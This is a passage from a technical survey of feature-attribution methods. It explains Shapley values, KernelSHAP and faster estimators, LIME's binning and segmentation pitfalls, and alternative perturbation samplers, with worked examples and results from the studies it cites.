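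Shapley values always have this property. They also give equal scores to features with equal effects, give zero to features that never change the output, and, when two models are added together, give each feature the sum of its scores in the two models. No other scoring rule has all four properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a related result to criticise LIME. It requires that the scores add up to the prediction, and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Among explanations that are linear in the mask, only Shapley values meet both requirements and give nothing to absent features. LIME's scores for the spam message fail the first requirement because, with the intercept, they add up to 0.88 instead of 0.90.

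### KernelSHAP: LIME with other weights

Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, computes Shapley values with LIME's own regression. It keeps the masks and the linear surrogate, drops the penalty, and replaces LIME's distance weights with

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where s is the number of features that the mask keeps and C(d, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. For four features, the weights are:

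| Features kept | Number of masks | Weight of each mask | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Infinite | – |

LIME gives a mask less weight the more features it removes. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so a mask that keeps only one of four features gets the same weight as a mask that removes only one. The Shapley value is therefore not local in LIME's sense, because inputs close to the reference influence it as much as inputs close to the instance.

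The infinite weights at the two ends mean that the surrogate must match the target model exactly there. With an intercept φ₀, this gives two equations:

φ₀ = v(no features)

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all features)

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for the reference. The software uses the equations to eliminate two unknowns, then fits the rest by ordinary weighted least squares.

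In the spam example, φ₀ is 0.18 and the two scores must add up to 0.72. Taken alone, the two remaining messages would give scores of 0.12 for "free" and 0.42 for "prize", which add up to 0.18 less than required. Because the two messages have equal weights, least squares divides the shortfall equally, giving 0.21 and 0.51, the same values as averaging over the two orders.

This constraint repairs the mismatch that Koriche and colleagues observed between LIME's surrogate and the model at the instance. For the earlier model that returns 1 only when two columns are both in the instance's bins, LIME gives each column 0.25 and its surrogate predicts 0.44 for the instance. With a reference outside both bins, each column's Shapley value is 0.5, and the surrogate predicts 1, as the model does. But the constraint holds for any sample of masks, even one far too small to give accurate scores, so scores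 that add up correctly are not evidence that KernelSHAP has made enough queries.

### What Shapley values leave open

The four properties single out one set of scores only after the designer has chosen v, and a model rarely has a natural output for an input with missing features. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices:

- Replace the missing features with fixed reference values.
- Replace them with values drawn from the data, without regard to the features that remain, and average the outputs. This is the interventional or marginal version.
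- Average the outputs over inputs that are likely given the features that remain. This is the conditional version.

The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can decide whether a feature gets a nonzero score. Suppose two columns always hold the same value, 1 for this instance and 0 on average, and the model returns the first column without using the second. The marginal version gives the first column a score of 1 and the second 0. The conditional version gives each column 0.5, because knowing either one is enough to know the output. A designer who wants to know what the model uses needs the marginal version. The conditional version measures what a feature's value reveals about the output, including through other features.

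Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. To make the values easier to compute, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal version. They also suggested the further option of assuming that the model is linear, which allows a single average input as the reference. When features are correlated, these shortcuts change the quantity being computed. The marginal version can also query the model on combinations that never occur in real data, such as a newborn's age with a pensioner's income. The conditional version avoids such combinations but requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

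Even a sensible reference affects the scores. In the two-column example, each score was 0.5 with a reference outside both bins. If the replacement values instead come from random rows, and each column lands in the instance's bin a quarter of the time, each score falls to 0.47. With no features fixed, the model then returns 1 for one row in 16, which leaves a smaller difference to divide between the columns.

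### Cheaper Shapley estimates

An exact calculation needs the value of all 2^d masks of d features, which is manageable for small tables. With 12 features and a fixed reference, it takes 4,096 model queries, one per mask, which is fewer than the 5,000 LIME makes by default. With 30 features there are over a billion masks, so KernelSHAP has to fit its regression to a sample of them. Marginal values require even more queries, because each mask needs an average over many reference rows.

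Several recent methods get more accuracy from the same number of queries. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how KernelSHAP picks its masks. KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to their weights, which strongly favours masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features. With 100 features, it draws masks that keep one feature about 25 times as often as masks that keep 50. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, draws masks in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how much the regression depends on each mask. They proved that this is equivalent to picking the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picking a random set of that size.

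Leverage SHAP provably achieves a nearly optimal fit with a number of queries roughly proportional to d log d, where d is the number of features. The error in its scores also depends on how well the best linear surrogate fits the model, so models with strong feature interactions need more queries. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. With ten queries per feature on census data, its median relative squared error was 0.0010, against 0.0049 for KernelSHAP. These tests used tree models, whose exact Shapley values are easy to calculate.

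Both programs get part of their accuracy from a simpler trick, paired sampling. Whenever the method queries a mask, it also queries the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features the first removes. In Musco and Witter's tests, this alone cut the error by about three quarters or more.

The spam example shows why paired sampling works. The full message scores 0.72 more than its opposite, the empty message, and "prize" alone scores 0.30 more than its opposite, "free" alone. These two differences are enough to calculate the Shapley values of both words, (0.72 + 0.30)/2 = 0.51 for "prize" and (0.72 − 0.30)/2 = 0.21 for "free". *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) proves that Shapley values always depend only on differences between opposite masks, and that paired sampling separates these differences from the rest of the model's behaviour.

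Their own method, OddSHAP, fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs to find important combinations of features, then runs a regression that includes only terms relevant to these differences. In a benchmark on eight tasks with about 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 estimators, 1.5, against 3.25 for Leverage SHAP. On crime data with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP. RegressionMSR, which fits trees and then corrects their errors, did better than OddSHAP on a text model with 14 features and an image model with 16.

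Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, took a related approach and added products of features to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate. They proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling already returns the same scores as a surrogate with a term for every pair of features. A designer who uses paired sampling therefore gains nothing from adding pairs and has to add products of three features instead. This takes a lot of computation, since the work of fitting the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

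There are now theoretical results for the original method as well. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) found that, with d features, on the order of d log⁴ d queries are sufficient for KernelSHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. The constants are unknown, so these rates show how the number of queries grows with d but can't be used to calculate how many to run.

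All of these methods reduce sampling noise without changing v, so they still reach the wrong answer if the reference is poor, although they use fewer queries.

### No explanation is best for every neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) put eight methods, including LIME, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, into one framework. Each method fits a linear model to the target model around the instance, but the methods differ in the neighbourhood they sample and the error they minimise. Some minimise the squared difference between the two models' outputs, while others minimise the squared difference between their gradients. Using gradients allows the framework to include methods that never run a regression.

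Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well a simple surrogate fits the target model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any surrogate of the same kind could achieve. It is zero when the target model is simple enough to be one of the surrogates, which makes the bound trivial.

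The cubic example shows the trade-off between accuracy near the instance and accuracy at the reference. The tangent at x = 1 is the line 3x − 2, and the line from the reference to the instance is x. At x = 1.1, the model returns 1.331, the tangent gives 1.3, and the line from the reference gives 1.1. At x = 0, the model and the line from the reference both give 0, but the tangent gives −2.

Some explanations can still be better than others under the theorem, because the neighbourhood where a surrogate fails may be one that no user cares about. Once the user has specified a neighbourhood and an error measure, the best surrogate is by definition the one with the lowest error in that neighbourhood.

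The same trade-off affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on life expectancy and home-equity loan data, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods that compare an input with a zero reference did best. When they added small random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The choice of test therefore largely determines which method does best, even if the designer chose it without considering what the explanation should measure.

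For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because they argue that an explanation of a linear model should return its coefficients. With a reference of zero, LIME and KernelSHAP instead return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This is a fault only if the user wants to know how sensitive the model is to each feature. For example, if a linear model adds 2 points per year of employment, a user who asks what a person's ten years contributed, compared with having none, would want the answer 20.

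They also give a stronger reason to avoid masks for some continuous features. A mask shows the model only two values of a feature, the instance's value and the reference value. If the output happens to be the same at both, the feature gets a score of zero, however much the output varies in between.

### From the user's question to the target quantity

Users often want to know what would happen if they changed something, and Shapley values are poorly suited to that. For example, if f(x) = 0.75x² − x, the instance is x = 1 and the reference is x = 0, then the Shapley value of x is f(1) − f(0) = −0.25. A user might conclude that lowering x would raise the output. But the slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so a small reduction in x would lower the output.

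Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers every method, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline and which treats additive models one feature at a time. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on such a score is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a feature near the instance. The proof shows that the score can be given any desired value by changing the model's behaviour far from the instance while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed.

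That is a worst case over all possible models, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing at finding which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

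*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concluded that common local explanations are informative only with some assumption about how simple or robust the model is. For instance, a gradient of 3 gives no information about the output one unit away unless there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To establish the right answers in their tests, they moved one feature to 20 nearby values and recorded the outputs. A designer with a question about a single feature can do the same for 20 queries, far fewer than LIME's default. The table applies this advice to common questions:

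| User's question | Target quantity | What the designer must state |
|---|---|---|
| How would a very small change in this feature affect the output? | Gradient at the instance | The feature's units |
| How does the output respond to changes of a typical size? | Averaged gradient | The size and shape of the noise |
| What would the output be with another value here? | Replacement effect | The other value |
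| How much did each feature contribute to the difference from a typical case? | Shapley value, with a fixed reference or the marginal version | The typical case or group |
| How much does knowing this feature's value reveal about the output? | Shapley value, conditional version | How the features depend on one another |
| What could I change to get a different decision? | Outputs for the changes that are possible | Which changes are possible |
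| Does the model respond to this feature at all? | Range of outputs as the feature varies | The values to try, and which other features stay fixed |

In the bank example, the refused customer could get Shapley values that use similar accepted applicants as the reference group. These would explain the difference between the applications, but the customer would still need to query the model directly to find out whether paying off a loan would change the decision.

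The regulator could first change only the applicant's sex and check whether the output changes. If the model never uses that column, the output will stay the same, and the gradient, replacement effect and marginal Shapley value will all be zero. The model could still treat men and women differently through correlated columns such as occupation. A conditional Shapley value can detect this because it can be nonzero for a column that the model does not use. Before choosing a score, the regulator has to decide whether discrimination means using the sex column directly or treating men and women differently through correlated columns.

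## Choosing the features the explanation refers to

LIME can only score the features that the designer defines. In a table these are ranges of values, and in an image they are patches of pixels. The boundaries between ranges or patches affect the scores, and extra queries can't correct a badly placed boundary.

### How bins can hide a column

By default, LIME cuts each numerical column of a table into four bins. For a linear model, a column's score settles at the model's coefficient times the gap between the average value in the instance's bin and the average across the other bins. Written out bin by bin, that is

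β_j = λ_j · 1/(p − 1) · Σ_b (μ_own − μ_b)

Here λ_j is the model's own coefficient for column j, p is the number of bins, μ_b is the average value that LIME draws from bin b, and μ_own is that average for the instance's bin.

Suppose the column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the instance is in the third bin. The gaps are 10, 5, 0 and −5, so the score is 10/3 times λ_j. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the instance is in the middle bin. The gaps add up to zero, so the score is zero however large λ_j is, and a user would conclude that the model ignores the column.

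Garreau and von Luxburg produced this cancellation with a linear model of ten such columns. They ran LIME 100 times, with 5,000 rows per run. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten scores close to zero.

The default of four bins can also fail if the data are skewed. Suppose the average incomes in the four bins are $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000. The first, second and fourth average $40,000, the same as the third, so when LIME explains any linear model, it gives income a score of zero for anyone in the third bin.

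The table below shows the scores for four values of the evenly spread column when λ_j is 1. The table's last column shows the KernelSHAP scores with replacement values drawn from the data. For a linear model, each of these scores is the coefficient times the value's distance from the average of the evenly spread column.

| Value | LIME, 4 bins | LIME, 5 bins | LIME, 50 bins | LIME, no bins | KernelSHAP |
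|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.20 | 5.77 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.77 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.02 | 5.77 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.77 | 4.9 |

With four bins, moving the value from 0.1 to −0.1 changes LIME's score from 3.33 to −3.33. The change of sign is reasonable in itself, since the value goes from above average to below it and KernelSHAP's score also changes sign. But KernelSHAP's score changes by only 0.2, while LIME's changes by 6.67 after staying constant for all values between 4.9 and 0.1.

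### Shared bins and distant bumps

Two instances that fall in the same bin of every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a model of wine quality by explaining two wines that fell in the same bins, and the two sets of scores were indistinguishable.

Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who earn less than $30,000, and one of LIME's bins runs from $25,000 to $45,000. LIME gives applicants earning $26,000 and $44,000 the same scores if their other details fall in the same bins, even though the model refuses the first and accepts the second.

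LIME can also give a column credit for something the model does far from the instance. Suppose a model has two columns, each cut into four bins, and returns 1 in one of the 16 boxes and 0 everywhere else. With equal weights, an instance inside that box gets a score of 0.25 for each column. An instance in the same bin of the first column but at the opposite end of the second also gets 0.25 for the first column, even though changing that column alone could not alter the output. This is because LIME averages over every row that shares the first column's bin, including rows inside the distant box. The second column scores −0.08.

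Distance weights only partly correct this. At the default kernel width for two columns, the first column's score is still 64 per cent of what it would be inside the box. It makes no difference whether the box is one bin away or three, because the mask records only that the bin has changed.

Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a two-column function with one bump and explained its predictions at three points, one near the bump and two farther away in line with it. The first column's score stayed high at both distant points. They expect fewer such alignments when there are many columns. But a model that uses only two of many columns would have the same problem, because the unused columns don't change the averages.

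### Repairs for tables

The repairs fix different errors, and most of them change what the explanation refers to:

| Repair | Error it mainly reduces | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| More bins | Shared bins, large jumps at edges | "Income between $31,200 and $31,900" |
| No bins | Cancellation, jumps at edges | "One standard deviation more income" |
| Bins fitted by a tree | Edges unrelated to the model's behaviour | "Income above $30,400" |
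| Bins fitted around one instance | The same, for that instance | Ranges that differ between applicants |
| Distances on raw values | Distant bumps, partly shared bins | The usual ranges, but different scores within one range |

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest thinner bins when the exact value matters. In the table of scores above, 50 bins bring LIME close to KernelSHAP. But with 50 bins, only about 100 of 5,000 rows would have a given column in the instance's bin, compared with 1,250 for four bins. This roughly triples the noise from the other columns in the score. Narrow ranges are also awkward to read, and few users would care whether $31,900 is inside the range or just outside it.

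A designer can instead turn the bins off. LIME then fits its surrogate to the values themselves, and each coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the training data. In the linear example, the slope is 5.77 at every value, so neither cancellation nor jumps occur. But the explanation no longer covers a range. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that it measures the importance of the raw features instead.

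Bins also fit some curves better than slopes do. If a patient's risk rises when body temperature is either too low or too high, a straight line through the whole range may be nearly flat, while a bin around normal temperatures would correctly get a negative score. In Patel's tests on income data, LIME's surrogate had a median R² of 0.545 without bins and 0.623 with them. LIME draws different altered rows in the two settings, so the comparison is not strict, but it gives no reason to expect that removing the bins would improve the fit.

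The third repair is to place the edges where the target model's output changes, whereas quartiles depend only on how the data are distributed. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, propose fitting a decision tree to the model's outputs, which splits the data so that outputs within each part are as similar as possible. They compared trees with quartile bins on two classification and two regression datasets. On housing data, a tree needed 80 boxes to give more uniform outcomes than quartile bins did with 441, and on diabetes data it needed 224, against 428. These tests used the real outcomes in place of a target model's outputs, and scored the trees on the data used to fit them, which favours the trees.

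Better bin edges may not improve the explanation if LIME then converts the bins into a mask. Suppose a model refuses people with low incomes, accepts those with middle incomes, and refuses those with high incomes because they no longer qualify for a scheme. For someone whose income is just inside the low range, a 0 in the mask stands for both the accepted middle incomes and the refused high ones.

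Sokol and Flach therefore recommend using the tree itself as the surrogate. Sokol and colleagues illustrated this on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the target model. Around one hand-picked point, a linear surrogate without bins put part of one crescent in the wrong class. A tree followed the forest's boundary closely and gave rules such as "blue if the first feature is at most 0.265". Such thresholds show what the model does, but users may find them harder to interpret than familiar age groups or income bands.

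The R package *localModel* (Biecek and Staniak, 2021) fits the ranges to a single instance. For each column, it computes a *ceteris paribus* profile, a curve of the model's output as that column varies and the others stay fixed. It then divides the column according to that curve. This works best when the curve has clear steps. A linear model gives a straight line with no natural place to cut, and if either of two columns is enough for approval, varying one may leave the curve flat. The profiles also take extra queries, for example 500 for ten columns at 50 values each. Because each applicant may get different ranges, explanations are hard to compare or add up across a dataset.

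Measuring distance on raw values reduces the influence of the distant bump. With a kernel width of 5, a row 5 units from the instance has a weight of 0.61, while a row 15 units away has a weight of 0.01. LIME's usual mask-based distance would weight them equally if both were outside the instance's bin. With raw distances, two instances in the same bin can also get different scores, because each has its own set of weights.

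Garreau and von Luxburg had analysed a version like this in *Explaining the Explainer*, with bins for the surrogate and raw values for the distances. In that version, some kernel widths reduced even a linear model's scores to zero, which cannot happen with the default weights. They suspect that the main cause was another simplification, drawing the values in every bin from the same bell curve. A designer who switches to raw distances should still try several kernel widths and put the columns on a common scale, so that the column with the largest numbers doesn't dominate the distances.

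### The noise from turning bins back into values

Turning a mask back into a table row also adds sampling noise. Sokol and Flach count two sources of randomness, the choice of another bin and the choice of a value inside it. For the evenly spread column with four bins, a score of 3.33 from 5,000 rows has a standard deviation of about 0.11, even if the model uses no other column. Most of this noise comes from the choice of bin. If each mask corresponded to only one input, as it does for images and text, this model's score would have no sampling noise.

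Sokol and colleagues recommend drawing complete rows first and working out their bins afterwards. LIME then never has to turn a bin back into a value. Some noise remains, because rows with the same mask still have different values and different outputs. The rows must also be near the instance but include some for which the model gives a different output. On a small flower dataset, Sokol and colleagues found that some sampling methods had trouble reaching the nearest decision boundary.

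### What image segments can reveal

For an image, LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score. If a segment contains both a dog's ear and some of the wall behind it, the explanation can't show which of the two the model used. If an object spans several segments, LIME divides its importance among them. Using more segments gives finer detail, but the surrogate then has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries.

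*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares many combinations of sampling, segmentation, smoothing and scoring, starting from RISE, a method that explains image models by randomly covering parts of the picture. How the scores were calculated made little difference, although most research concentrates on it. Segmentation had a significant effect, as did giving scores to individual pixels rather than whole segments.

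LIME usually relies on older algorithms that group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, such as Quickshift and SLIC. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced them with Segment Anything, a model trained on a large collection of images to outline objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, prepares the segments in five steps:

1. Segment Anything outlines everything it finds in the image, including objects inside other objects.
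2. DSEG-LIME discards segments smaller than 500 pixels.
3. It arranges the rest in a tree, so that a door comes under the car it belongs to.
4. It keeps the top level of the tree and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment.
5. LIME scores these segments. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the highest-scoring ones into their parts and runs LIME again.

The main tests used only the top level, with 100 ImageNet photographs, the classifier EfficientNetB4 and 256 altered images per explanation. Knab and colleagues adjusted four older segmentation algorithms to produce about as many segments as DSEG-LIME, which averaged 21. They then covered the few segments that each explanation marked as important. With ordinary LIME scoring, this changed the classifier's prediction for 72 of the 100 images with DSEG-LIME and for 33 to 44 with the older algorithms.

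Other results favored DSEG-LIME less clearly. When only the important segments stayed visible, the classifier kept its prediction for 77 images with DSEG-LIME and 79 with Watershed, one of the older algorithms. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also slightly larger (0.17 on the paper's measure of size, against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others), which may explain some of its advantage when the important segments were covered. Its scores were hardly more stable over 16 repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.010 against 0.011 or 0.012. It took about 1.8 times as long as SLIC, but no longer than Quickshift.

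In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, people rated DSEG-LIME's explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best algorithm. But participants judged whether the explanations made sense to them, and an outlined car can look convincing even if the classifier only responds to the badge on its bonnet. Splitting the car into its parts might reveal this if the badge gets its own segment. Knab and colleagues also warn that DSEG-LIME may do worse than older algorithms where choosing meaningful segments takes specialist knowledge.

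### Segmenting scanned documents

The choice of features can matter a lot for scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 320,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared SLIC and Quickshift with regular grids and with boxes around the text found by text-recognition software.

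The table shows some of the results. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs. The insertion test starts from a fully covered page and uncovers the regions in order of importance, so a high score means that the model quickly recovered its confidence. The deletion test covers regions in the same order, and a low score is better.

| Regions | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
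|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The most stable explanations came from a grid of 16 rectangles drawn without regard to what is on the page. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations less stable than SLIC's. Much of the gain in stability therefore seems to come from having fewer regions. This study did not hold the number of regions constant, unlike the one on DSEG-LIME.

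Part of the text boxes' advantage in the insertion and deletion scores may come from how the tests handle the background. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region cut the boxes' insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised their deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36.

The better evidence for text boxes comes from a shortcut that LIME with SLIC segments mostly missed. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier research had found that models rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC produced plenty of segments, but it tended to merge the small code with the paper around it.

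They chose the 15 pages because the text boxes had found the code there, and they don't report how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. The result still shows that someone who reads only the top of the list can miss a shortcut because of the segmentation.

### Checking the bins and segments

A designer can check for cancellation before querying the model. For each column, the designer takes the average of the instance's bin, subtracts the average of the other bins' averages, and divides the difference by the column's standard deviation. If the result is close to zero, LIME will give that column a low score for any roughly linear model. The designer can then move the bin edges or turn binning off.

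The next check is to run LIME with four, five and ten bins, using several seeds for each, and compare the average scores. Differences much larger than the spread between seeds come from the bins. Reusing the same seeds for each number of bins removes less noise here than in most comparisons, because LIME draws different rows when the bins change.

Comparisons of explanations should include the scores as well as the ranking. When Patel grouped the ages in a model's input, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its usual variation between runs, but the top three features typically stayed the same. R² isn't a reliable sign of such changes either, since LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even where LIME's score for age clearly changed.

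If a column's score looks suspicious, the designer can vary only that column and plot the model's outputs. A steady slope with a LIME score near zero suggests cancellation. A flat line with a large score suggests a distant bump, although the line can also be flat because another column is enough to decide the output. Varying the two columns together would distinguish these cases.

For images, the equivalent is to run LIME with two segmentations with similar numbers of segments, give each pixel its segment's score and compare the two maps. Where the maps disagree, the designer can split the segment and run LIME again. Anything small that could serve as a shortcut, such as a watermark, a date stamp or an identification code, should have its own segment from the start. The designer can then cover just that segment and query the model once to measure directly how much the prediction depends on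 it, though the result also depends on what covers the segment.

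## Generating perturbed inputs that make sense

LIME changes each feature without regard to the values of the others. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) criticises this because real features are often correlated. In a table of census records, LIME may query the model about a 19-year-old with a doctorate, or about a husband who has never married. It then has to fit the surrogate to the model's outputs for these inputs too.

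Burger measures rare inputs, such as the 19-year-old, separately from impossible ones, such as the never-married husband, because a sampler can have either problem without the other. For example, it may reproduce every correlation in the data and still generate negative ages.

### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Burger took two artificial columns with a correlation of 0.95 and added noise to 30 points. An altered point counted as rare if its probability density was lower than that of 90 per cent of the original data. When the noise was half as large as the data's spread, changing the columns independently made 38 per cent of the points rare, while noise with the same correlation as the data made 1 per cent rare.

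The same happened with real data when the correlation was strong. In a breast cancer dataset, mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise made 66 per cent of the altered points unusual, compared with 12 per cent for correlated noise. For mean radius and mean texture, whose correlation is about 0.31, both figures were about 7 per cent.

Noise that matched the correlations still produced impossible inputs. Burger altered 250 census records in five columns: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Independent noise broke a physical rule in 72.9 per cent of the altered records, compared with 73.2 per cent for correlated noise. Most of these records had a negative capital gain or loss, and neither column can go below zero.

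These rates are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If a person has no capital gains or losses, both columns start at zero, and symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time. With independent noise, both stay at zero or above with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one is negative in 75 per cent of the altered records. With correlated noise, the probability of at least one negative value is

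3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.5 would only reduce it to 67 per cent.

LIME's default sampler for tables avoids this error. It draws only from within its bins, which span the range of the training data, so it can't draw a negative capital gain. With the bins turned off, LIME can draw values outside that range. In a second census test, 5.3 per cent of LIME's rows contained such a value, but only 0.2 per cent broke a physical rule. The numerical columns in that test were age and working hours, which are seldom close to zero. The rules Burger lists also apply to one column at a time, so a never-married husband would not have counted as a violation.

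A designer who can write down such rules can discard impossible inputs before querying the model. At a failure rate of 73 per cent, the sampler would have to draw about 3.7 inputs for each usable one, but the discarded inputs would require no queries.

### How LIME's samples differ from real data

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's altered inputs could come from the same distribution as real ones. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared the altered versions with the post's nearest neighbours in the training data. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero only when two distributions are identical. With 20 texts per group, the test found a difference, which they call data shift, for all 717 posts. The model's outputs for the two groups also differed, which they call label shift, for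 72 per cent of the posts with 20 texts per group and for all of them with 200. Both shifts also appeared for all 188 photographs they tested.

Some difference is unavoidable because LIME's altered texts contain only words from one post, while the neighbours are other posts. Larger samples also make any difference easier to detect. The evidence that the shift makes explanations worse is weaker, because Rahnama and Boström found lower fidelity with larger shifts only in certain cases.

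Burger compared the explanations themselves, using six samplers to explain 250 predictions while keeping LIME's weighting and regression the same. The target model was a random forest with six columns of the census data as its inputs. The first sampler drew whole records from the 150 training records nearest to the instance. The second repeated this with a new draw, to show how much the explanations vary by chance. Three others shuffled columns within the resampled records, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns. The last was LIME's own sampler, with the bins turned off.

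| Sampler | Top feature differs from the first sampler's | Unusual inputs | Squared error on nearby records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, resampled | – | 4.2% | 0.0064 |
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 4.2% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 4.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 4.8% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 4.8% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own | 90.0% | 35.9% | 0.0172 |

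LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a redraw. Burger cautions that this does not isolate a single cause, because LIME's sampler differed from the others in several ways. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) notes that LIME draws from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where the instance is. LIME's inputs were therefore more spread out and had a different centre. Their columns were also independent. The error figures also favour the resampled records, because Burger measured them on 50 real records close to the instance.

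The shuffled samples test the effect of independence more cleanly, and that effect was small. Shuffling every column changed the top feature in 20 per cent of cases and hardly affected the error. Much of LIME's 90 per cent therefore probably comes from how far its inputs are from the instance. But neighbouring records are already alike, so shuffling their columns produces few odd combinations. Independence might do more harm over a wider area.

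### Using or imitating the training data

The most direct repair is to query the model only on real records. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan (2019) introduced in *DLIME*, does this in three steps:

1. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every record in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups.
2. It finds the training record nearest to the instance.
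3. It fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for all the records in that record's cluster.

None of these steps is random, so DLIME always returns the same explanation. Zafar and Khan ran both DLIME and LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between runs was zero for DLIME and between 9 and 58 per cent for LIME.

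DLIME's zero follows from its design and is not evidence that its explanations are correct. Zafar and Khan split all three datasets into just two clusters, so the "local" neighbourhood could include half the patients or more. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, so an even split would leave 32 records to estimate about 20 coefficients. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may make the explanations less accurate. The problem is worst for unusual patients, whose nearest records may be quite unlike them.

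Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) object to reusing training records at all, because the target model may have memorised them, and its outputs on memorised records do not show how it treats new inputs. Their method, ALIME, draws a large pool of random points in advance, then uses an autoencoder to find the ones close to the instance. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. ALIME keeps the points whose codes are nearest to the instance's code and gives the closest ones the most weight.

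On the same three medical datasets, ALIME's surrogate matched the target model better than LIME's, and its coefficients varied less between runs. Some of this gain may come from keeping the nearest points in a large pool. ALIME still draws its points from a Gaussian distribution, so if the pool contains no plausible inputs near the instance, the autoencoder can't add any. It may even favour implausible ones, because Shankaranarayana and Runje train it to remove noise, which could lead it to give an odd input almost the same code as the ordinary input next to it.

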